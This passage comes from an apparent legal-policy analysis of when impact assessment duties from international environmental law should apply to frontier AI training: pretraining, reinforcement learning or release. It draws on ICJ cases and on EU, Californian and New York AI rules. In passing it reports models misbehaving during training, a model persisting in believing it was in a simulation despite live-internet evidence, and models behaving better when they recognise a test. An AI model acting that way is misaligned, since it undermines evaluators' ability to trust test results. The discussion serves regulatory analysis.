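The answer depends on what the assessment has to cover. An assessment of a pulp mill would be useless if it examined the construction but ignored the effluent. Similarly, a developer that starts pretraining normally plans to train the model further and use it. If those steps are part of the same project, the assessor must consider them before pretraining starts. Otherwise, the risk of internal misconduct is a weak reason for an assessment at that point. The risk of theft is a reason for one in either case, because the weights need protection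 from the first day of the run.

### Whether anyone can refuse a finished model

The D.C. Circuit treated a new technology as a capital investment that, once ready for the market, "acts to compel" its own use. Company A's figures show how this could happen. Suppose it expects sales to bring in $500 million more than it costs to run the model. If a regulator forbids the project before training, the company loses an expected profit of $83 million, because it saves the $417 million that training would have cost. If the regulator refuses after training, the company loses the full $500 million. The risk to people abroad is the same in both cases, but the company has about six times as much to lose after training, and so more reason to fight the decision.

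The reactor programme is the best counterexample. The agency had predicted that by 2000 breeder reactors would have as much capacity as all American power stations had in the early 1970s. But Congress stopped funding the demonstration plant in 1983, and the country never built the predicted fleet. AI companies also hold models back. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists pauses in model launches among the voluntary steps that Anthropic says it has taken.

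So governments and companies can resist the pressure that investment creates. But stopping the reactor took a decade and several changes of government, while a developer may go from finished training to sale in a few months. Companies also find it easier to pause a launch by choice than to accept a refusal from outside. This premise describes a tendency and is the weakest of the four. It adds a reason to assess early but could not establish a legal duty by itself.

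### What the law asks of research

The International Court of Justice gave some support to the fourth premise when it faulted Costa Rica for a study that came too late to shape the design of its road. But a road causes damage where it is built, and it is less clear whether customary law demands the same foresight from people who are still developing a technology. The closest discussion concerns solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space, for instance by spraying particles from aircraft into the upper atmosphere.

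Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, distinguishes three readings of the duty to prevent cross-border harm. On the strictest, States must give up a technology that is incompatible with the duty. At a minimum, they may not deploy it until they can exclude harm abroad with certainty. The middle reading allows development that meets legal safeguards, mostly procedural ones such as transparency and impact assessment. On the weakest, the law regulates only side effects, so a State may pursue the technology if it takes reasonable steps to reduce the harm.

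Sulyok rejects the weakest reading because it would leave the duty with almost no preventive function, though she thinks that even under this reading a State would owe at least a prior impact assessment. The three readings therefore differ much more on whether the activity may go ahead than on whether someone must assess it first. For AI, the strictest reading would forbid many training runs outright, which few States would accept. The middle reading fits the Court's judgments best, since they require assessment and consultation but give the neighbouring State no veto.

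This still leaves unclear when a prior assessment is due, because "prior" could mean before the research or before the use. Sulyok notes that it is an open question whether research demands the same level of care as deployment. She also reports that the European Commission's chief scientific advisers recommended working towards a moratorium on both deployment and large-scale outdoor experiments. The recommendation distinguishes activities by how far their effects may reach, so an activity can fall under the moratorium even if it is called an experiment. A large pretraining run is hard to classify this way. It costs as much as an industrial project, but its effects stay inside the data centre unless someone steals the weights or the model acts on outside systems.

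Sulyok adds that no court has yet found a breach of the forward-looking part of the duty where no material harm had occurred. That seems right for the duty to prevent harm as a whole, but the claim is too broad if it covers the duty to assess, which Costa Rica breached even though Nicaragua failed to prove significant harm.

Someone who favours a later date can accept the fourth premise and still reject the conclusion. After pretraining, Company A can still add safeguards, restrict access or keep the model off the market. An assessment in October would therefore come in time to affect the decision to sell, but too late to affect the choice of data or security during the run. The fourth premise supports assessing pretraining only in combination with the first, and only for the choices that cannot be changed afterwards.

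### The run that Anthropic postponed

In November 2026 Anthropic showed that the start of a pretraining run can be a separate decision about risk. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the passage. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required a higher standard of security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its makers intend) than it had reached. The delay was mainly to improve the protection of the weights and the model's alignment. According to Lotz, the company was ready to wait longer if necessary.

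Amodei did not attribute the delay to any incident, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had paused training earlier in the year after their models misbehaved. Here the managers compared a planned run with a standard, found that they did not yet meet it, and waited. A preliminary assessment would involve much the same exercise, but a public authority would check the result.

The delay's effect is disputed. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research at the company continued, though Lifland thought that figure slightly too low. A commenter on LessWrong wondered whether Anthropic had reached a natural gap between runs and would spend the time on other training. Lifland's estimate concerns the pace of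 progress, and a delay that hardly slows it can still leave the weights better guarded. The commenter's doubt is harder to dismiss, since outsiders cannot see the company's original schedule.

The episode shows in practice that a developer has something to examine before training begins, though it carries no legal weight as custom because a company's choice is not State practice. Amodei wants legislation to go further. Under his proposal, which Lifland quotes, companies would complete a risk assessment each time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and the government could block either step if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The assessment would cover alignment, monitoring and security, all of which a company can examine before the model exists.

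### Forecasting a model before it exists

The most serious objection to assessment at this stage is that nobody knows what a model will be able to do until it is trained. Uruguay made a similar complaint about missing data, but its engineers already knew what a pulp mill does. The strength of the objection for AI depends on what the assessor is trying to predict.

#### Average performance

Developers can forecast a model's overall error quite well. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in 2023, is the classic demonstration. The company trained a series of much smaller models and fitted a curve to their results:

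*L(C) = aCᵇ + c*

Here *C* is the computation used in training and *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. The constants *a*, *b* and *c* come from the small runs, and *c* is the loss that would remain however large the run became. Each small run used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, yet the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI made this forecast shortly after the main run started, without using partial results.

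OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using runs with at most a thousandth of the computation. The forecasts were good for most levels of difficulty, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones at judging whether a bet that happened to turn out badly had been wise, but GPT-4 unexpectedly reversed this trend.

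#### Particular abilities

Later work found the same contrast on a larger scale. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, Owen (2024) extrapolated results to models trained with ten times more computation. The forecasts missed by 6 percentage points for the average over a broad collection of tasks and by 18 for individual tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed published attempts to predict performance on specific tasks from a model's loss and found a close fit to a simple trend in only 39 percent of cases.

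Forecasts of practical skills can still be useful. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale and colleagues, February 2025) predicted that by the start of 2026 the best systems would solve 87 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. The best published score by then was about 81 percent. An assessor relying on the forecast would have been roughly right about the skill of the coming models, though it covered the whole field, not one planned training run.

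A dangerous ability is harder to predict than an ordinary test score because it may require many steps that all have to succeed, so small errors in estimating each step compound. Suppose a cyberattack has ten steps and success at one does not affect the others. A model that manages each step 80 percent of the time completes the attack in about 11 percent of attempts. At 90 percent per step, it completes the attack in about 35 percent. A forecaster who predicted 80 percent per step when the true rate was 90 would underestimate the attack's success rate by a factor of about three.

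Small models may also fail such a task every time, which leaves no trend to extend. The curves also describe pretraining, while some of the worst conduct appears only after reinforcement learning. Anthropic said that in the incident at the British institute, its model continued to believe it was in a simulation even after encountering evidence that it was connected to the live internet. Measuring how well the model predicted text would not have revealed this in advance.

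#### How much foresight an assessment needs

The objection therefore succeeds against an assessment that claims to list a model's dangerous abilities before training, but the duty does not require such an assessment. The D.C. Circuit wrote that the American statute required "predictions, but not prophecy", and that a statement should show where the uncertainties lie and could be amended as knowledge grew. In international law, the preliminary assessment need only determine whether there is a risk of significant harm.

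An earlier model also gives the assessor a starting point. If a company's current model can already help someone break into a hospital's network, and the company is spending $417 million to build a more capable one, it would be strange to assume that the new model will be harmless. This reasoning works for a training run meant to advance the frontier, but it works badly for the first model to acquire an ability that no earlier model had. In that case, the assessor can only warn of the possibility and give an estimate with wide margins of error.

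This uncertainty is a poor reason to skip the assessment, since the rule covers even a small chance of disaster, but it does limit what an authority can decide before the training run. The authority can judge whether the weights will be safe from theft, whether the developer should exclude anything from the training data, and whether the developer has a way to stop the run, but not whether safeguards against misuse will work on a model that nobody has tested.

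### A pretraining run on the four factors

Company A's run does well on three of the D.C. Circuit's factors and has a mixed result on the other.

| Factor | Breeder programme, 1973 | Company A's pretraining run |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood and nearness of commercial use | Demonstration plant due by 1980 | Strong: sale planned seven months after the run starts |
| Information on effects and alternatives | Estimates of waste and land use up to 2000 | Mixed: good on security and scale, poor on particular dangerous abilities |
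| Irretrievable commitments | Over $100 million a year, and slower work on rival designs | Fairly strong: about $417 million and the choice of data, but release remains open |
| Severity of effects | Waste hazardous for hundreds of years | Strong if the model could help cause mass harm |

The case for assessing the training run is stronger than it was for the reactor, because the run's effects are nearer and the court called even a plant seven years away "far from speculative". The second factor includes alternatives, and Company A knows a good deal about these because it could compare a smaller run, a filtered dataset or a later start before committing itself. Experts disagree most about severity. Their disagreement is largely about how likely a catastrophe is, while the court asked how bad the effects would be if the technology succeeded.

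Together, the factors favour some assessment before the run, but they do not show that pretraining is the only decision that matters. The D.C. Circuit made no such claim about research. It expected later statements on individual plants to cover whatever the programme statement had left out.

### Legal duties that begin before or during training

California nearly enacted a duty of this kind. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost above $100 million, so Company A's run would have qualified. Before starting training, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down completely, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or enable mass casualties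 or similarly grave harm before using or releasing it, but not before starting training.

That division closely matches what developers can forecast. Before training, the bill required what a developer can know and arrange at that point, and it left measuring the model's abilities until the model existed. Newsom objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized ones might be equally dangerous. His objection concerns which training runs the law should cover and leaves open whether a covered run needs attention before it starts.

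The EU's AI Act is in force and requires much less at this stage. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has capabilities matching those of the most advanced models, and so poses systemic risk. According to European Commission guidance, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, once the model meets this threshold or it becomes known that it will. The duty can apply this early because, according to the Act's preamble, training takes considerable planning, including allocating computing power in advance, so a provider can know before training ends that its model will meet the threshold.

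Company A would cross the threshold on the third day of an 87-day run. If it planned from the outset to sell the model in Europe, it knew in January that the model would meet the threshold, and its notice was due well before training began in April. The company could argue in the notice that its model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission disagreed, the duties to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and protect it from theft would apply from the moment it met the threshold, with most of the run still to come. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines.

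The notice informs an authority that a large model is coming, but it is not an impact assessment, and the company may begin training without waiting for a reply. The authority that received the notice would still find it hard to claim it did not know about the run. But if State A is outside the European Union, the notice goes to EU authorities in Brussels, and the government with jurisdiction over the run may not be told.

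## Further training by the same developer: the same project or a new one

Suppose State A finished its impact assessment by April, before Company A began pretraining. In July the company starts reinforcement learning, which uses another 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and runs on its 100,000 chips for about 35 days. Whether the April assessment covers this training depends on whether it is part of the same project or a new one. Courts have faced this question in cases about schemes with several parts and about old plants that an operator wants to change.

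### The mill's water and the mill's port

In September 2006, nineteen months after the initial authorization for the Botnia mill, a Uruguayan ministry allowed the company to take water from the river. Argentina argued that this needed its own notice to the river commission. Uruguay replied that the water was part of the mill project and that the treaty did not require a notice for every step. The International Court of Justice agreed with Uruguay, holding in a single sentence that taking the water was "an integral part of the commissioning" of the mill and so needed no separate notice.

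The Court treated the port beside the Botnia mill differently. Uruguay had authorized the port's construction in July 2005 without informing the commission, and the Court named the port alongside the two mills when it found a breach. It did so even though the port served only the Botnia mill and the initial authorization had covered both that mill and the port.

The judges did not explain the contrast, but the most likely reason is that the two steps differed in what they added to the risk. A pulp mill cannot run without water, so anyone who studies a plan for a mill will already consider the water intake. The port involved dredging and building on the river bed, which could disturb the river even if the mill never opened. On this reading, a later step is an integral part of a project if the project cannot operate as planned without it and it brings no separate source of harm. The number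 of permits seems to matter little, since the water intake counted as part of the mill despite having its own permit, and the port needed a notice even though it shared the mill's initial permit.

This test has weak support. Both governments accepted that the commission should have been told about the port, so the Court did not have to decide that point. The Court was also applying a treaty duty to inform a commission, not defining what an impact assessment must cover. Since Uruguay had not properly informed the commission about the mill itself, the question about the water made little difference to the outcome.

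The only reason an integral step needs no separate notice is that the notice about the whole project should already include it. So if Company A calls reinforcement learning an integral part of its project, it also accepts that the April assessment had to examine reinforcement learning.

### Dividing a project to avoid the assessment

European and American courts have both refused to let a developer present each step as a small project of its own.

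In 1999 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled against Ireland, which required an assessment of peat extraction only on sites larger than 50 hectares. Ireland did not dispute that every peat project had gone without an assessment, although mechanized digging was steadily destroying valuable bogs. The court held that a State may not set thresholds by size alone if this lets a series of smaller projects escape assessment despite their combined effect.

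The American example is *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), decided by the federal appeals court for the western states. The US Forest Service planned a road into an Idaho forest so that it could sell the timber there, but it assessed only the road and left the timber sales for later. The court found that the sales could not go ahead without the road and that the agency would not have built the road without the sales, so the agency had to assess them together. The judges added that a finished road would make later decisions more likely to favour logging, the same worry about sunk investment that arose over the breeder reactor.

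American law has since become more lenient. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an agency approving an 88-mile railway in Utah did not have to study the oil drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. It treated those as separate projects and told courts to defer to agencies on how far a review must extend. The ruling mainly frees agencies from studying what others may build later. Reinforcement learning is Company A's own next step, so the reasoning about the forest road fits it better.

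Company A meets the forest-road test fairly easily. It cannot do the reinforcement learning without the pretrained model, and it would be unlikely to spend $417 million on a pretrained model that it did not intend to train further. Some developers, however, publish pretrained models for others to finish, so the State has to ask what the developer plans to do next.

The Irish case is relevant to how a State counts training compute. Company A could divide its reinforcement learning into twelve runs of 10²⁵ FLOP each. If the law exempted every run below 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, all twelve would be exempt, although together they amount to the same 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A State can avoid this by applying the threshold to the total training since the last assessment.

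### Major changes to an approved activity

Under Article 6 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a State must require a new authorization for "any major change" in a risky activity. The United Nations commentary defines this as a change that may increase the risk or alter its nature or scope. Its examples include new production capacity, the large-scale use of new technology in an existing activity, and a runway change that sends aircraft in another direction. The runway change puts different people under the flight path even if the airport does not grow. Since Article 7 requires an assessment before any decision on authorization, a major change needs an assessment too.

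Article 6 also covers activities already under way, and it requires the State to review any permits it has issued for them. If State A passed a licensing law in 2027, it could not permanently exempt Company A's model on the ground that pretraining took place in 2026. The commentary assumes that a State that refuses permission for an existing activity would stop it.

A binding treaty takes the same approach. The *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (the Espoo Convention), adopted in 1991 under the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), defines a "proposed activity" as "any activity or any major change to an activity" on which a national authority has to decide. According to a UNECE guide, the convention normally applies only to listed activities, such as power stations, refineries and pulp mills. AI training is not on the list, so the convention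 is only an analogy here. The definition also has a familiar gap, because a change that no authority has to approve is not a proposed activity.

#### Ten more years for two reactors

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-411/17* (2019) shows how a court decides whether a change is big enough. In 2003 Belgium decided to close its nuclear reactors after 40 years of operation. In 2015 its parliament passed a law extending the life of two reactors at Doel, near the Dutch border, by about ten years, along with €700 million of modernization works. It did so without an environmental assessment.

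The law did not mention the works, which appeared in a later agreement between the State and the reactors' owner. The court still treated the extension and the works as one project, because they were closely connected and parliament must have known that the works would be necessary. It judged the risk similar in scale to that of first starting the reactors. An assessment, including of cross-border effects, was therefore due before parliament adopted the law, even though one of the reactors needed a further permit to restart.

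Belgium had to carry out a new assessment even though the reactors, the site and the owner had not changed. A developer therefore cannot avoid a new assessment merely by showing that it is still working on the same model.

The Doel ruling depended on the modernization works. vLex's *The EIA directive* collects case law under which a decision about an existing airport is not a "project" under the EU directive if it involves no works that alter the site. ClientEarth's *Advocate General recommends CJEU to correct its Environmental Impact Assessment case law*, a note by an environmental law charity, reports that the court's adviser in the Doel case challenged that precedent, but the judges did not overturn it. Under EU law, then, running an unchanged plant for longer does not by itself require a new assessment.

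Reinforcement learning is more like the modernization works than a longer operating life, because it changes the model itself. The wording of the EU directive requires a change to a physical site, which reinforcement learning does not make. The United Nations commentary has no such condition and mentions changes in the type or volume of production as possible parts of a major change.

#### More road and more dredging

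In the San Juan judgment, the International Court of Justice applied a similar idea under customary law. It held that Costa Rica must assess any further risky works, whether on the road or elsewhere beside the river. The Court set no minimum size for these works, and Costa Rica accepted the obligation.

Nicaragua had not needed a cross-border assessment for its dredging, but it promised to carry out a new study covering harm to Costa Rica, and to notify and consult Costa Rica, before any "substantial expansion" of the programme. The Court took note of this promise without deciding whether the law required it. In discussing a treaty on wetlands, the Court also said the evidence did not show that the dredging, unless expanded, was likely to change a protected wetland. A finding that an activity is safe enough therefore applies to the activity as planned, and a State cannot rely on it for a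 much larger one.

### What reinforcement learning adds to a model

In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported the results of training its pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, further by reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a computer could check. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school pupils, the share of problems the model solved in a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. A fuller account in *Nature* that September gave the final figure as 77.9 percent. The reinforcement learning took about 101,000 chip-hours, or 3.8 percent of the 2.66 million used for pretraining.

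DeepSeek then made its main model, R1, by combining reinforcement learning with training on worked examples. The company compared it with DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same pretraining run that had received more conventional further training.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 59.1% | 71.5% |
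| Codeforces, share of human contestants beaten | 58.7% | 96.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 42.0% | 49.2% |

The improvement on software repairs was small. DeepSeek explained that it had done little reinforcement learning on these tasks because checking each attempt took too long. A model's gains therefore depend heavily on the tasks its developer chooses for training, and the developer can choose them long after pretraining ends.

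Some researchers doubt that this training creates new abilities. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues found that pretrained models, given enough attempts at each problem, solved at least as many problems as versions that had gone through reinforcement learning. If this holds generally, pretraining supplies most of the ability and later training makes it dependable. This would be a reason to assess pretraining, but later training could still make a model more dangerous, because a ten-step cyberattack depends on reliability at every step.

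School mathematics is also a poor measure of danger. The DeepSeek results show that a short period of further training can greatly change what a model does reliably, but they don't show that the training produced a dangerous skill. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are more direct evidence of how this training can change a model's behavior.

The share of computation that goes into reinforcement learning has grown quickly. When the American developer xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much computation as pretraining. In February 2026 the coding company Cursor announced Composer 1.5, for which it had increased reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same pretrained model. Cursor said this later training had used more computation than pretraining the model.

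A rule that counts only pretraining would miss much of this further training. If a developer pretrains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then uses the same amount for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but a pretraining threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would not apply. Developers could also deliberately stay below the threshold by moving computation from pretraining to the later stage. Counting all training would solve that problem, but it would not cover a case like DeepSeek's, where total computation rose by only about 4 percent while the model's mathematics score increased almost fivefold.

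### When planned training becomes a major change

If Company A planned reinforcement learning from the start, it is an integral part of the project under the forest-road reasoning, and the assessment due in April had to consider it. A later departure from the plan, including unplanned reinforcement learning, is a major change if it may increase or alter the risk.

Company A could make several kinds of change:

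- In July, the managers add a large set of hacking exercises to a plan that had covered mathematics and office work. The amount of computation stays the same, but the nature of the risk changes. State A should have a new assessment before this training starts.
- The following March, the company trains the model again, with three times as much reinforcement learning as before. This is comparable to adding production capacity at a factory or substantially expanding the dredging of a river.
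- In August, staff adjust the scoring so that the model writes shorter answers. This alters the weights too, but nobody would reasonably call it a major change.

A developer could try to avoid new assessments by describing its first plan so broadly that nothing departs from it. An assessment that only mentioned "further training" should not count as covering the hacking exercises. As with Costa Rica's road, the assessment must be able to influence the design, which it cannot do for training that the plan does not describe. Whether further training needs a new assessment should therefore depend on whether the assessor examined its risks, however broadly the developer worded the plan.

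The opposite danger is that officials would have to approve every experiment. Researchers make many small choices during reinforcement learning, often daily, and some will have effects that nobody expected. The word "major" spares developers most of these approvals, but the commentary gives no number or percentage for it, so someone has to turn it into a rule that a company can apply before it starts a training run.

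This account also assumes that State A made a first assessment. If it did not, it cannot argue that reinforcement learning was only a small change to an approved project, because no authority had approved the project. Whether a change is major depends on how it compares with something that an authority has examined.

### Three existing ways to count later training

#### One lifecycle in the European Union

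The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as the same model from the start of its large pretraining run through everything the original developer later does to it, before or after release. The Commission chose this broad approach because developers merge, compress and retrain their models in ways that make it hard to distinguish one model from another. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes the developer's own later training as "never a new model". A separate computation threshold, which can make a company that modifies a model the provider of a new one, applies only to companies other than the original developer.

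A developer may need to assess the same model more than once. The European Commission expects developers of the riskiest models to assess them continuously, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before "key decisions". A company that signs the voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act must update its report on a model if, for instance, further training has materially changed the model's capabilities. If the company made the change deliberately, it must finish updating the report before it puts the changed version on the market.

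For Company A, this means reinforcement learning does not create a new model, but the duty to assess the risk continues throughout the summer. The company therefore gains nothing by splitting the work into stages. But "key decisions" is a loose phrase, and the company is the first to interpret it. A continuous duty may also never require an authority to approve or refuse the work. The guidelines are not binding, although the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

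The Commission's rules on counting computation are also broad. Developers must normally count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, including computation used to make private training data. That should cover most of reinforcement learning, where the model generates attempts and learns from them. One exception is distillation, where a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The developer need not count the computation used to train the larger model. A company could therefore have a very capable small model with a modest official total, which would be a poor measure of the model's risk.

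#### A running total in California

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The developer that spent 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on each stage would therefore come under the law partway through its reinforcement learning. Company A had already crossed the threshold during pretraining, so the law applies regardless of its later training.

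Another provision of SB 53 comes closer to the idea of a major change by requiring a developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law does not define that phrase. The report is also not due until deployment, so Company A could complete its reinforcement learning in August without publishing anything about it until November.

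#### A separate limit in a draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organization that wants governments to halt the race towards superhuman AI, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for training that follows pretraining. Company A's pretraining is 300 times the first limit, and its reinforcement learning is 1,200 times the second.

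No State has adopted this draft, and it contains a ban where the duty to prevent harm requires only an assessment. The idea of two limits is still useful, because a tenth of the computation can matter when a developer uses it on a model that already has broad abilities. At the chip speed assumed for Company A, DeepSeek's run of 101,000 chip-hours would be at most about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly above the lower limit. A run of that size would add little to a running total, but it could exceed a separate limit.

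### Computation, ability or time as the trigger

AI companies have faced the same problem in their safety policies, because they need to know when an earlier evaluation no longer holds. At first they relied on "effective compute", which is computation adjusted for improvements in training methods.

| Company and policy | When to evaluate again |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Each time effective compute doubles |
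| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Each time effective compute grows sixfold, or after three months of progress in fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | When effective compute grows fourfold in risky areas, or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods |

The range, from twofold to sixfold, suggests that nobody had a scientific basis for a particular multiple. OpenAI's revised policy of April 2025 relies more on judgment, covering new frontier models and updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability. In February 2026 Anthropic introduced risk reports that it would publish every three to six months. Like Anthropic's delay, these policies are not State practice, but they show which triggers developers can apply in practice.

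A company knows in advance how much computation it will use, and a government can roughly check the amount from the number of chips and the length of the run. Of the three triggers, only computation can work reliably before training, when the duty to assess arises. But it is a poor measure of what the training does. Company A's reinforcement learning raises its raw total from 3 × 10²⁶ to 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of 1.4. Unless better methods raised the effective total much further, none of the three early policies would have required a new evaluation on the basis of computation.

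Lawyers have noticed the same difficulty with smaller models. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that some institutions have used a modest dataset and little computation to quickly change what an open model can do. They were modifying other developers' models, but the original developer can use the same methods.

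Under Article 6, what matters is whether a change may increase or alter the risk. Measuring a model's ability, for example by testing whether it can break into a network, gives better evidence of that than counting operations. The main drawback is that a test can reveal a dangerous ability only after the model has acquired it, so testing cannot by itself satisfy a duty to assess the training beforehand. A poor result may also mean that the testers did not know how to get the best out of the model. Yue's pretrained models, for example, would have looked weak if given only one attempt per problem.

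Elapsed time is the weakest indicator of risk, since a company may train a model intensively for a month and then leave it alone for a year. The Doel case does not support a rule based on time alone, because the court relied on the works that accompanied the extension. New knowledge about an unchanged model should be handled through monitoring. Fixed review dates are still useful for catching gradual change. If a developer makes fifty small updates in half a year, each may be too minor to notice, but a scheduled review requires someone to compare the latest version with the one the assessor examined.

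For Company A, a review six months after the April assessment would fall in October, before the November sale but two months after reinforcement learning ends and a month after staff begin to use the model. With a time limit alone, the review would therefore come too late to address the risks inside the company.

The triggers work better together than separately. State A can use the amount of computation, or a planned change in the kind of training, to recognise before July that it should look at the reinforcement learning again. Tests at set points during the run can show whether the model has gone beyond what the assessor expected, and a scheduled review can find changes that the earlier checks missed. Due diligence requires a State to detect an increase in risk early enough to act, but customary law does not prescribe this combination of triggers, and a State could choose another that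 meets the requirement.

Suppose the April assessment assumed that the model could find flaws in software but not carry out a whole attack on a company's network. In late July, about two-thirds of the way through reinforcement learning, the model completes such an attack in 30 percent of test attempts. The training is using exactly as much computation as the company planned, and the six-month review is more than two months away, but the risk has grown well beyond what anyone assessed. State A needs a new assessment before it lets Company A continue the training, and the company should keep the weights under tighter security in the meantime.

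## Deployment as the assessed project, inside the company and outside

Company A finishes training its model in August. Its staff start using the model in September, and customers get access in November. State A could argue that everything up to August was preparation and that the project to be assessed begins only when somebody puts the model to use.

### The case for waiting until release

Most of the harm people fear from AI requires someone to use a finished model. A file of weights on a guarded computer doesn't help anyone make a pathogen. Argentina's worry about the pulp mills was similar, because a mill discharges nothing into the river until it runs.

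The evidence is also much better at the end of development. In October, testers can ask Company A's model for help with a cyberattack, try to get past its safeguards and count how often they succeed. In January, they could only extrapolate from older and smaller models. A release also has a date and a senior manager who decides on it, unlike most of the choices researchers make during reinforcement learning. Developers never release some of the models they train, so a State that waited until deployment would have fewer models to study.

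Tests before release may overstate how well a model will behave in ordinary use, because some models show signs of recognising a test and may behave better during it.

The comparison with the mill only partly supports this argument. The expected discharge determined what the assessment had to examine, but the assessment was due before the mill discharged anything. The International Court of Justice faulted Uruguay for authorizing the Botnia mill in February 2005, almost 33 months before it began operating in November 2007. The better evidence in October is a good reason to assess Company A's model then, but it does not excuse State A for having no assessment in April, when the state could still influence the training data and the protection of the weights.

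### What AI laws require at release

Most AI laws nevertheless place their main duties at or near release.

#### "Placing on the market" in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer becomes the "provider" of a general-purpose model by placing it on the market. The Act defines this as first making the model available on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission's examples include access through an online interface, a download, a copy on a customer's own computers and a chatbot on a website. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that, under a legal fiction in the Act's preamble, a company that builds its own model into a product and sells only the product also counts as having placed the model on the market.

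If a company plans to sell its model in Europe, its duties can begin as early as pretraining, but they may never apply to a company that never intends to sell there. If a developer clearly and unequivocally excludes the EU market, a customer who then builds the model into a product for Europe becomes the provider instead.

The Act's voluntary Code of Practice sets out a timetable. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant part, signatories run lighter tests throughout a model's life. The company chooses when to run them, for instance after a certain amount of computation or when more people get access. At least before placing the model on the market, it must also complete a full assessment:

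1. identify the systemic risks that the model poses;
2. analyse each of them;
3. decide whether they are acceptable;
4. if they are not, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

The company records the outcome in a Model Report. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, what could undermine that conclusion, how large the safety margins are and how the company decided to proceed. It must also include the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and any available reports from independent evaluators. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers that the chapter's minimum standard goes far beyond current industry practice.

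The signatory must give the EU's AI Office access to the report by the time it places the model on the market. If the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it provides an interim version with the main justification without delay. So the company must finish its assessment before the sale, but the AI Office may not have read it by then, and the company does not need its approval to sell. Uruguay also had studies when it authorized the mills, and it was still in breach because Argentina had not received them. The comparison is loose because the AI Office is a regulator and not a neighbouring State, but in both cases the outside party receives the assessment too late to affect the decision.

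#### Release reports in American states

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "deploy" as letting a third party use, copy or alter a frontier model, or build it into other software. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. By the time it deploys a model, the developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

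New York's RAISE Act copies these release duties almost word for word. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note on the law firm Wiley's site, reports that the governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

*Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) points out that neither law explicitly requires particular tests. A company could therefore publish a summary of a rather thin assessment. Gluck adds that, even before release, New York does not let a large developer "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, so although the rule looks a little like an authorization for training,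 it gives officials no information about the risk of a particular training run.

#### China's rules for public services

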